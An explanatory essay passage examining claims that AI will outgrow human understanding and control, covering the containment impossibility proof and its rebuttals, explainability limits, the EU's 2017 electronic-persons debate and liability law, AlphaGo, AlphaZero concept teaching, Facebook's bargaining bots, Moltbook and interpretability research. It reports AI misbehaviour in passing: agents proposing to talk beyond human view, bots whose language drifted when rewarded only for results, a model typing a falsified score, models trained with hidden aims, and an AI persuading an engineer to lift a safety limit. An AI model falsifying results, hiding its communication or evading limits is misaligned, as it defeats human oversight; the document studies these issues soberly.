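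A machine may not need to surpass people in every field to be dangerous. People have never matched squirrels at remembering where nuts are buried, yet people decide whether the squirrels' wood becomes a car park. Kelly's objection is stronger against the popular picture of intelligence as a ladder, with the mouse at the bottom, Einstein near the top and the machine a few rungs above him. It also weakens forecasts that a machine that improves quickly at programming will improve as quickly at everything else.

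The same doubt affects comparisons with animals, such as Vinge's remark about people and rabbits. In an email discussion of his ideas, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated whether people could understand posthumans, the greatly enhanced successors of human beings. The programmer Hal Finney began by calling this kind of analogy "attractive". But people, unlike rabbits, can ask for an explanation, write it down and have someone else check it, although they might still not understand it.

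Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a different criticism in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), arguing that writers such as Moravec had adopted the pattern of Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. In those prophecies, believers feel out of place in the present world and expect a sudden transformation, after which people will live in a perfected world with new and better bodies. In Moravec's version, people copy their minds into machines and escape death.

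Parts of Vinge's paper fit Geraci's pattern well. Vinge considers immortality, imagines a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and ends by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that God is what mind becomes once it has grown beyond our comprehension. The pattern is a poor fit for Wiener's bottle factory, where nobody is saved and the owner only goes bankrupt.

A prediction can sound religious and still be true, as when a doctor warns a smoker to change his life or die. Geraci's comparison is more useful as a reason to watch how believers respond when a predicted date passes. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some of them reinterpreted the prophecy when he did not. Vinge gave a date and described the signs that would count against him, which makes his forecast easier to test than most prophecies. If 2030 passes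 without a superhuman intelligence, he will have been wrong about the date, and anyone who then proposes a later one should explain why.

### A proof about harmful programs

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with mathematics. They claimed to show that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence, because no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will harm people. Their preprint appeared in a journal in 2021.

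The proof starts from the *halting problem*, which Turing studied in the 1930s. The problem is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Suppose a checker could do this correctly for every program and input. A programmer could then use it to build a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. It then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that the program would stop, and stopping otherwise. If the programmer gives Contrary its own text, the checker's prediction will be wrong, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

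Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can read any program and its input and always report correctly whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with an input *I*, where *T* itself can do no harm because it has no contact with the outside world.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
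4. The new program harms people if *T* stops, and does not harm them if *T* runs forever.
5. Harm's report on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops. Since no checker can reveal this for every program, Harm cannot exist.

For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the gates of a dam if it finds one. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody had proved it when the paper appeared. A perfect harm checker would have had to determine whether one exists to decide whether the program was safe.

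The proof is correct but reveals little about superintelligence in particular, because it would also apply to a word processor that can run small programs, as many can. The paper brings in superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to run any program. It also applies a related result, Rice's theorem, to intelligence itself, and concludes that we might not even know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes this, finding that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent or contained.

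Fox also argues that a machine that obeys the laws of physics can compute only what an ordinary computer could compute with enough time. If so, the limit applies to a superintelligence too. It could not build a perfect checker for the successors it designs, so it would have some of the same trouble checking them that we have checking it.

### Checking one program at a time

The theorem rules out a test that works on every program, but not a proof about a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2021 version, explaining that the halting problem does not make every program unpredictable. Their abstract, which had called "such containment" impossible, now refers to "total containment". They also added that, at best, the error rate could be as small as people liked but not zero. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent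 machines*, was much broader than this result.

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected to how news reports had presented the paper. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the theorem with the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, even though people can prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers routinely work out what a particular program will do, and researchers have proved that an operating system meets its specification. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

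People can prove something about a system even if they cannot predict one of its parts. Suppose that at the waterworks in the earlier example, a short, separate program passes on the dose an AI requests or 4 milligrams per litre, whichever is smaller. The engineers may not know what dose the AI will request, but they can prove that the program will never pass on more than 4 milligrams per litre. If the AI never finishes its calculation, a timer can apply a standard dose.

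A checker can also be safe without being perfect. It can answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and its owner can run only the programs marked "safe". This would block some harmless programs, including the dam program if the missing number does not exist. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a machine containable only if the method stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A cautious owner could accept some unnecessary refusals, though competitors might not.

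The paper expresses doubt that such methods would be much use for a superintelligence, since verification works on restricted programs and inputs, while a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must deal with the whole world. This is a better argument than the theorem, but it is a practical one. Nobody has defined "harm people" precisely enough to use in a proof. The chlorine limit holds only if the AI has no other way to affect the water, such as persuading an engineer to remove the limit. CSER similarly concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences even if no theorem makes them unpredictable.

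One of the paper's own examples has since shown that particular cases can be solved. A *busy beaver* is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before it stops. The 2021 paper reported that researchers believed about 40 of the machines with five internal states would never stop, but could not prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the question by deciding whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, with a proof checked by computer. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. No method will do this for every number of states, and the effort needed for five, the first new value in over forty years, suggests how quickly the work grows. AI systems are vastly larger than these machines, but engineers, unlike busy beaver researchers, can choose designs that are easier to check.

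### Explanations that leave nothing out

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also claimed that some AI decisions would be impossible to explain or understand. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines *unexplainability* as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. It defines *incomprehensibility* as the inability of any human to completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

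He gives the example of a mortgage program that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every number in the program's network would be useless to the applicant, while one that named only the two most important facts would leave out the other 98, which also affected the result.

But an explanation can be accurate without being complete. Suppose the program reports that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more, with everything else the same. Anyone with access to the program can test this by changing only the income figure. If the claim is true, the explanation is fully accurate, and the applicant can understand and use it. By Yampolskiy's standard, nobody could explain why a ball broke a window either, because a complete account would have to cover every molecule in the ball and the glass.

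He supports the claim with a result about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, even counting the empty one, so no code can give each three-digit string its own shorter version. The same is true at any length. If an explanation has to be shorter than the full model and lose nothing, some decisions will have no explanation. But the result shows only that some strings resist compression, not that an AI's important decisions are among them. People explaining something also rarely try to preserve every detail.

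Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem, as Lem's Golem does. He matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, so that unprovable truths become decisions that nobody can explain. He makes a serious concession when he admits that the matching does not preserve the meaning of a decision. A computer's decision is caused by a calculation, and a machine with enough time could record every step of it. The record might be useless to a person, but not because of Gödel's theorem.

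His chess example is more convincing. A program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. A club player can follow the whole explanation if the opponent has only one legal reply each time. If there are three, the opponent's eleven replies create 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play, which a computer can check but a person cannot. Whether a person can understand a complete explanation therefore depends on the decision. Even when they can't, they might still grasp the main idea, such as that the king cannot escape the corner.

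Yampolskiy suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has ever scored so high. The figure has the same problem as Lem's IQ of 10,000, and IQ does not measure how hard a concept is. The comparison between human short-term memory, which holds about seven items, and a machine that holds a trillion overstates the human limit, because people write things down and divide the work. Wiener's point that understanding can come too late is stronger, and it does not depend on any explanation being impossible.

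As a remedy, Yampolskiy considered limiting an AI to decisions that it knows it can explain. He advised against this because those would not always be the best decisions, and the loss might itself affect safety. But people already accept that kind of loss in other fields. A company may reject a supplier's cheapest bid because the accounts make no sense, even if the bid would have turned out well. The loss from insisting on explanations depends on how much better the unexplained decisions are, which the impossibility results do not measure.

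## The European Parliament and electronic persons, 2015 to 2020

A committee of the European Parliament examined who should pay when a robot injures someone. In the resulting 2017 resolution, members mentioned *Frankenstein*, cited Asimov's Laws and accepted that AI might one day surpass human intellect. They also asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", who would themselves owe compensation for the damage they caused.

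### From working group to resolution

Normally only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws, but the Parliament can ask it for a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. In 2015 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group to prepare such a request, according to *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study the committee commissioned. The group delivered a draft report on 31 May 2016. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, was responsible for the text. Members of various committees then proposed 926 amendments, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's business.

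The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report on 12 January 2017, according to European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence*. MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* gives the vote as 17 to two, with two abstentions.

Published accounts differ on the result of the full Parliament's vote on 16 February. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats those figures. The minutes, which the European Parliament (2017) published in the EU's Official Journal, give 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. The minutes are almost certainly right, because they list the summary's figures as the result of a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a passage about strict liability. The summary's writer probably copied the wrong line.

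The difference matters because such a request needs a majority of all the Parliament's members, including those who are absent. The Parliament had 751 seats, so the resolution needed 376 votes and passed with 20 more than that, rather than 75 more.

The passage on electronic persons came closer to defeat. A group of more than 38 members and the Eurosceptic EFDD group moved to delete it and lost by 285 votes to 313. If 15 members had changed sides, the deletion would have passed. Parltrack's breakdown shows that German and French Greens voted for deletion along with Polish conservatives and the French far right, so the vote did not follow the usual left-right lines. German Christian Democrats split 16 to 12.

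Delvaux was unhappy with the result because of two deletions, rather than because of electronic persons. Members had struck out a recital that raised the possibility of taxing robots' work and a passage that called for a debate on a basic income. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* quotes her complaint about a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

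### Frankenstein in a resolution

The final resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), was not binding. Like other EU resolutions, it starts with recitals, which are lettered paragraphs giving reasons, and continues with numbered paragraphs making requests. Most of its 68 numbered paragraphs deal with practical subjects such as drones, surgical training and technical standards. The old fear that AI will surpass and escape human understanding appears in a handful of places.

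In recital A, members wrote that people had "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines", citing Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem and Karel Čapek's robot. The examples are odd because none of these creatures is a machine in the ordinary sense. The Golem is made of clay, Frankenstein's monster and Čapek's robot are made of flesh, and Pygmalion's statue turns into a living woman. Pygmalion's story is also not frightening, since he marries the statue. Members credited Čapek with coining the word "robot", although he said that his brother Josef had suggested it. The Parliament kept the recital after the liberal ALDE group and the far-right ENF group asked for a separate vote on it.

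In recital P, members wrote that "ultimately there is a possibility" that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. The draft of May 2016 had said this might happen within a few decades. It had also warned that if people failed to prepare, they might lose the ability to control their own creation, and perhaps to decide their own destiny and ensure the survival of the species. The committee removed the date and the warning before the text reached the full Parliament. The remaining claim is hard to object to, because "ultimately", "possibility", "long-term" and "could" each weaken it.

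In recital T, members treated Asimov's Laws as rules for the people who design, produce and operate robots, because the Laws cannot be converted into machine code. A designer can follow the First Law by not building dangerous robots, but the Second, which requires obedience to human orders, makes sense for her only as an instruction to build obedient robots. Members do not seem to have confused science fiction with reality. In the European Parliament's record of speeches about the vote, *Ρυθμίσεις αστικού δικαίου στον τομέα της ρομποτικής* (2017), the British socialist Alex Mayer says that she prepared by meeting a robot, and that she also met some human experts because "science fiction hasn't yet become science fact".

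In paragraph 3 of the resolution, members considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". In an annex, Parliament made this demand more practical by asking designers to build in kill switches and to program robots so that users can undo unwanted actions where possible. Members cannot have meant that a person should approve every action, because a car that brakes by itself to avoid a child has to act before the driver can respond. The AI Act of 2024 required human oversight of high-risk systems.

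In paragraph 12, members considered that it "must always be possible" to reduce an AI system's computations to a form that people can comprehend. They also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box", a recorder like the one in an aircraft. Lem had used the same phrase for a device whose inner workings nobody knows, which is the problem the Parliament's recorder was meant to address. Engineers could not always make a system's computations comprehensible in 2017, when many systems already relied on large neural networks. The annex sets a lower standard, allowing explanations, "even if limited", that are suited to experts, operators and users.

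Finally, in paragraph 59, the Parliament asks the Commission to study six possible ways of dealing with damage that robots cause. The last, point (f), is to create a legal status "in the long run" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would become electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they cause. The Parliament did not grant this status to any robot or ask the Commission to do so.

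### The liability gap

Members considered electronic persons because they thought that existing law might leave some victims without compensation. Suppose a delivery robot leaves the factory in good order and spends several months learning its way around a town. It learns to save time by cutting across the exit of a car park, and one morning it knocks over a cyclist, who breaks her wrist. She can try two claims:

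1. She can claim against the manufacturer under the EU's product liability directive of 1985. She has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. The manufacturer may reply that the robot had no defect when it left the factory.
2. She can claim against the owner for negligence. The owner may reply that nobody could have foreseen what the robot would learn.

If both replies succeed, she gets nothing. Members expected this problem to grow because new robots would learn from their own experience and behave in a "unique and unforeseeable manner". Paragraph 12 would not solve it, because a recorder might show the court afterwards why the robot crossed the exit, but that would not prove that the owner could have predicted it.

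If the robot were an electronic person, the cyclist could claim against the robot. But a robot has only the money that somebody gives it, and the other five points in paragraph 59 already describe ways to provide that money, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register that links each robot to its fund.

A shared fund pays victims in full whether or not robots are legal persons. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 robots cause ten accidents a year and each accident costs €50,000, the total is €500,000, so a yearly payment of €50 per robot covers every accident. If each robot's €50 instead went into a separate account, that account would hold €1,000 after twenty years, and a victim who could claim only against that robot would recover at most a fiftieth of her loss.

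The gap was also smaller than some of the recitals suggest. In recital AF, members wrote that the traditional rules "will not suffice" when a robot takes autonomous decisions. But in recital AD they had acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they did nothing wrong. Many countries already apply this rule to dog owners, who must pay when their dog bites someone even if it has never bitten anyone before. A legislature could close the gap by applying the same rule to the owners of delivery robots, without creating a new kind of legal person.

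### The study the committee commissioned

Nathalie Nevejans, a legal scholar at the University of Artois in France, completed her study of the draft in October 2016. She supported new liability rules but urged the committee to resist calls to give robots a legal personality "based on science fiction". In her view, supporters of the idea had taken their picture of the robot as a thinking creature and humanity's alter ego from novels and films.

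Her main argument compares robots with companies, which are legal persons only because human beings act for them. If a human being acts for a robot in the same way, that person is the real legal actor and the electronic person serves no purpose. If no one does, the law would be treating a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will as an independent actor. Nevejans added that insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

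The first half of this argument is incomplete, because a legal device can be useful even when people act through it. Companies, for example, let thousands of investors own a railway together without each signing every contract. Supporters of electronic persons therefore needed to name a comparable benefit for robots. They named compensation, and Nevejans was right that insurance can provide it.

She also argued that legal personality would bring unwanted rights, asking whether a farm robot could demand leave, or a care robot a salary before it looked after an elderly person. This is her weakest argument, because a legislature can choose which rights to grant. Companies, for example, are legal persons but cannot retire or take a holiday. The draft did give grounds for the objection, though, since it proposed electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations" and explored the idea that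 robots might receive payment.

Nevejans was much less sceptical about machines that might become conscious. She wrote that if robots ever became conscious, and so more powerful, more intelligent and "almost immortal", humanity in its current form would be "doomed to collapse" and might even die out through natural selection. She wanted strict regulation of any research that might make a robot conscious, and of robots that copy themselves. She thought this fear, unlike the fear in the old myths, was now "rooted in reality", and cited warnings by Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Joy.

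The two positions are compatible, because someone can deny rights to today's machines and still worry about later ones. But she did not apply the same standard of evidence to both. Warnings from famous people show only that the fear had spread. Her argument also assumes that a conscious robot would be superior to humans. Mice are probably conscious but are less capable than humans, and a chess program can beat every human player without being conscious of the board.

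Nevejans also advised against the term "smart robot", which she thought might frighten Europeans or lead them to expect machines that were almost human. She linked this to a specifically Western fear of robots.

### What the committee changed

By January 2017 the committee had softened the draft in several places:

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing people | Possible within a few decades, with a threat to human control and survival | Possible "in the long-term" |
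| Asimov's Laws | Addressed to designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware, if they ever do | Addressed to the same people, with no mention of self-awareness |
| A robot that learns more | Other people bear less responsibility | Its trainer bears more |
| Electronic persons | Specific rights and obligations, including making good any damage | Responsibility for damage, and only "in the long run" |
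| Definition of a smart robot | No mention of life | "absence of life in the biological sense" |

The third change was probably the most important in practice. Under the draft, a company could have reduced its responsibility by giving its robot more autonomy. The resolution reverses this and adds that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". The last row conflicts with the young Samuel Butler's proposal that machines were a new kingdom of life.

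Some of these changes match Nevejans's recommendations. She had objected to the reference to self-awareness and to the idea that a machine might be responsible for its own acts. But the committee kept electronic persons and the term "smart robot", both of which she had opposed. Because there were also hundreds of amendments, it is hard to say whose advice the committee followed. At least one cut left a sentence incomplete. Point (b) of paragraph 59 still says that a compensation fund would "not only" pay victims, but no "but also" follows. Nevejans had cited the draft version of this point as the one that explored payment for robots.

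### Persons like companies

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published a fuller reply to the idea, "Of, for, and by the people", later in 2017. Unlike Nevejans, they accepted that a legislature could make a machine a legal person. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties, and lawmakers can grant some without the others. But Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concluded that making machines legal persons would not help the people the law exists to serve.

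They had two main worries. People might avoid liability by putting a risky activity in the name of an electronic person with few assets. A robot that violated someone's rights might also be impossible to hold to account, since a court cannot deter it with a fine or prison. They judged that these problems outweighed any moral interest a machine might have in being a person, which they thought highly uncertain.

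The first worry has a precedent in the International Tin Council, an organisation of states with its own legal personality that bought tin to keep up the price. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and the British courts ruled that its creditors could not recover the debts from the member states. The resolution offered victims of robots some protection against a similar result. In paragraph 52, members insisted that no future law should restrict compensation just because a non-human agent had caused the damage, except in cases of damage to property.

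In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter against electronic persons. They wrote that the proposal overestimated even the most advanced robots and that science fiction and sensational news reports had distorted its account of robots. They also considered three legal models for the status. A status modelled on a human being would give robots human rights. The company and trust models both require people to represent or manage the legal person.

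Supporters replied that a legal person need not resemble a human being. As Politico reported at the time, they argued that electronic personality would put robots on a par with companies and would not allow robots to marry or claim human rights. This is a good answer to the objection that only a conscious being can be a legal person, because companies are not conscious and courts deal with them every day.

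But companies also need other safeguards. A company has directors, whom a court can disqualify or imprison, and it has to keep accounts. In some cases a court can make its owners pay its debts. If a legislature required electronic persons to have a human representative, a minimum amount of money and insurance, the cyclist with the broken wrist would be well protected, but she would be equally well protected if the robot's owner had to meet the same requirements. The supporters showed that electronic persons were possible, which Bryson and her colleagues had already accepted, but they did not show that anyone needed them.

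### The rules the EU adopted instead

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. Its first reaction seems to have been that much of the necessary law already existed. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports a response to the Parliament's request that cited existing EU legislation on robots, including directives on machinery and general product safety. In November 2019, a group of experts advising the Commission concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. It reasoned that even when a fully autonomous system causes harm, the risk generally belongs to a person or company that the law already recognises.

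The Parliament agreed the following year. In a resolution of 20 October 2020, drafted by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, members wrote that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Members asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. Operators of other systems would have to pay unless they could show they were not at fault. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, a much larger majority than in 2017.

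The Commission did not adopt that scheme either. In September 2022 it proposed two directives. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

The other became the new Product Liability Directive of 2024, which will replace the 1985 directive for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that a robot was in good order when it left the factory. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that the victim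 would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, she need only show that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

The cyclist would therefore have a better chance against the manufacturer than in 2017, even if no engineer could explain to the court why the robot had learned to cross the exit. But she would still have to rely on national law to claim against an owner who had trained the robot carelessly. The directive would not help someone whose only loss was financial, such as a person refused a loan because of a faulty program.

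## How far people understand AI systems, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 a program beat one of the world's best Go players, and one of its moves baffled nearly everyone watching. In 2017 the European Parliament wanted people to be able to understand every AI system's computations.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, at Go in Seoul in March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points and try to surround territory. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Textbooks advised against playing there so early because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the side. AlphaGo won that game and the match. An online feature at Google Arts & Culture describes move 37 as one that "no experienced human player would ever have played". According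 to the feature, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose it.

AlphaGo could produce that figure because its engineers first trained it on thousands of expert games, which taught it the moves people tend to make. They then had it play against versions of itself. Google DeepMind explains that one neural network proposed moves and another predicted the winner, while the program searched ahead through possible moves. About 325 points were empty at move 37, so a player choosing at random would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of making AlphaGo's move. The estimate for an expert was about thirty times lower, so the move went strongly against human habit.

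But people can understand a move even when its estimate is low. Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in ten thousand chance of being played, and he went on to win. Nobody thinks Lee's move was beyond human understanding. Go players have since explained much of move 37 too, mainly by its influence on the centre of the board.

Move 37 is therefore good evidence that a program can be hard to predict, but weak evidence that it uses concepts no human could grasp. AlphaGo was also opaque, like other neural networks. Lee said he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him it was creative.

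### Lessons for grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested directly whether people can learn what such a program has discovered. They looked for concepts in the network of AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, so that a position can lie further along it or less far. They worked in four steps:

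1. They searched for directions that helped to explain why AlphaZero preferred one sequence of moves to another.
2. They kept a concept only if a second AI system could learn it from examples and then use it to choose moves.
3. They compared the remaining concepts with patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and dropped those that human games accounted for just as well. This removed another 27.1 per cent.
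4. They turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles.

Four grandmasters then took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title a year later. Each first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper gives the scores as percentages. Since each player got four puzzles for each of three or four concepts at every stage, it is easy to work out the numbers behind them:

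| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24. This is encouraging, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. On the other hand, a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, and the players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes before settling on another.

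One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one sequence of moves, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces and a lasting advantage in position. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four plans before the lesson and two of four afterwards. A player who studied another concept, gaining space while behind in material, found the right move before the lesson but missed the one in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had not learned the concept. They suggest that AlphaZero lacks the rules of thumb that people learn as beginners, such as getting the king to safety early, and so applies familiar ideas in unusual situations.

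The study is the best evidence here against the claim that machines think in concepts people can't understand, because it shows that people can learn some of the knowledge hidden in an opaque network. But its abstract overstates this by calling that knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The researchers had already discarded concepts that a second machine could not learn, so the study can't show how many unteachable concepts there are. They also chose some of the strongest players in the world as pupils, and even these players missed 28 of the 52 final puzzles.

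### Facebook's bargaining programs

The scientists in *Colossus* could no longer follow what their computers were saying once the machines settled on a language of their own. In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two programs because they, too, had invented a secret language.

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the paper behind these reports, describes two programs that bargained over a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different numbers of points to each program. The researchers collected a large set of negotiations between people and trained the programs to imitate them. Training the programs next to win points made them better at bargaining. But points depended on the deal and not on the quality of the English, and when both programs kept adjusting to each other, their sentences broke down into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The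 researchers solved this by changing only one program at a time, so that it still had to bargain with a partner that used ordinary English.

The paper treats the problem as a technical nuisance. Its conclusion suggests future work on making the programs' sentences more varied "without diverging from human language". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, complained that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

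The newspapers correctly reported that the programs had drifted away from English, but misjudged why it mattered. The programs may have repeated words as a crude way of counting, and their messages concerned only books, hats and balls. The text was opaque like a stranger's shorthand, and there is no reason to think it expressed an idea people could not have. The cause is still worth remembering, because a program rewarded only for results has no particular incentive to keep its language readable.

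### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its slogan invites humans "to observe". According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site's homepage soon claimed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. People shared screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness and proposing to talk where humans could not follow.

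Researchers disagreed about whether machines had written the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are "no human users in the interaction loop". The site described itself that way, but *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers did not check whether all the accounts were non-human. The busiest account they recorded published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, day and night. This strongly suggests automation, but people can also automate the posting of text they wrote themselves.

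*When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people shaped much of what the agents wrote. An agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and subjects, and the agent posts within those limits. The study also found that people got around the site's checks to run spam campaigns.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used timing to separate what agents did on their own from what their owners prompted. An agent left to itself tends to wake and post at regular intervals, and an owner who steps in disrupts that rhythm. This evidence is not conclusive, since a faulty server could also disrupt it. But the talk of machine consciousness came from agents that showed clear signs of human involvement. Among the agents that seemed to be acting alone, 93.8 per cent of comments were direct replies to a post, with no further conversation, and the agents returned each other's comments 23 times less often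 than people do on human social networks.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds its data equally consistent with agents having an unfamiliar kind of social life and with a thin imitation of human behaviour. Moltbook is therefore almost no evidence that machines have passed beyond our understanding. The models behind the agents were opaque, as all large language models are, but the main uncertainty about the famous posts was who had written them.

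### Reading a model from the inside

Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's output in its internal numbers. A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. The list at the last layer determines which token the model is likely to write next, but the lists at earlier layers have no labels to show what their numbers represent.

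In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a way of reading some of them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the numbers at one layer would alter the numbers at the last layer, for the current token and for later ones, averaged over a thousand sample texts:

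*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(chosen layer)

Here *h* is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, and *J* is a table that converts that list into the form used at the last layer. The model's ordinary output step then turns the converted list into a ranking of words. The average is meant to show what a pattern tends to make the model write in general, not just in one sentence.

For example, the researchers asked a version of Anthropic's Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered "8" without writing "spider", but the lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". This is much stronger evidence than the word's appearance alone, because it shows that the model used the pattern to reach its answer.

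The researchers also split the model's internal pattern for a concept into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variation. They asked the model to pick an item from a category such as sports, then replaced the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. Replacing only the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced only the remainder. The lens reads a small part of the model, but that part strongly affects what the model can report.

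Language models also rely on processing outside the part that researchers can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part. The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When the researchers removed the readable contents, the model still wrote well and answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero.

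At any one layer, the readable part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's numbers. Variation measures how much the numbers differ, not how important they are, so this figure does not mean that people understand 10 per cent of a language model. The lens also returns a list of words with no grammar. In one test, it returned "manipulation" while a model was typing a falsified score. The word could reflect a plan or merely describe the act. The researchers could check such readings most easily in models that they or their colleagues had trained to have a hidden aim. In one of these, the lens returned "reward" and "bias", the subjects of that aim, even on unrelated questions. It returned neither word in an ordinary model.

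Anthropic calls the lens imperfect and does not know what determines which concepts enter the readable part. The company was also studying its own products, but Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the results on a model that anyone can download.

These results weaken the claim that language models are completely opaque. They provide less evidence about whether the models have concepts beyond human understanding, because the basic lens can find only concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary. If a model had a concept that people have no word for, the lens would at best show a few related words. Schut and colleagues had a better chance of finding such a concept because they looked for patterns that human games did not explain.

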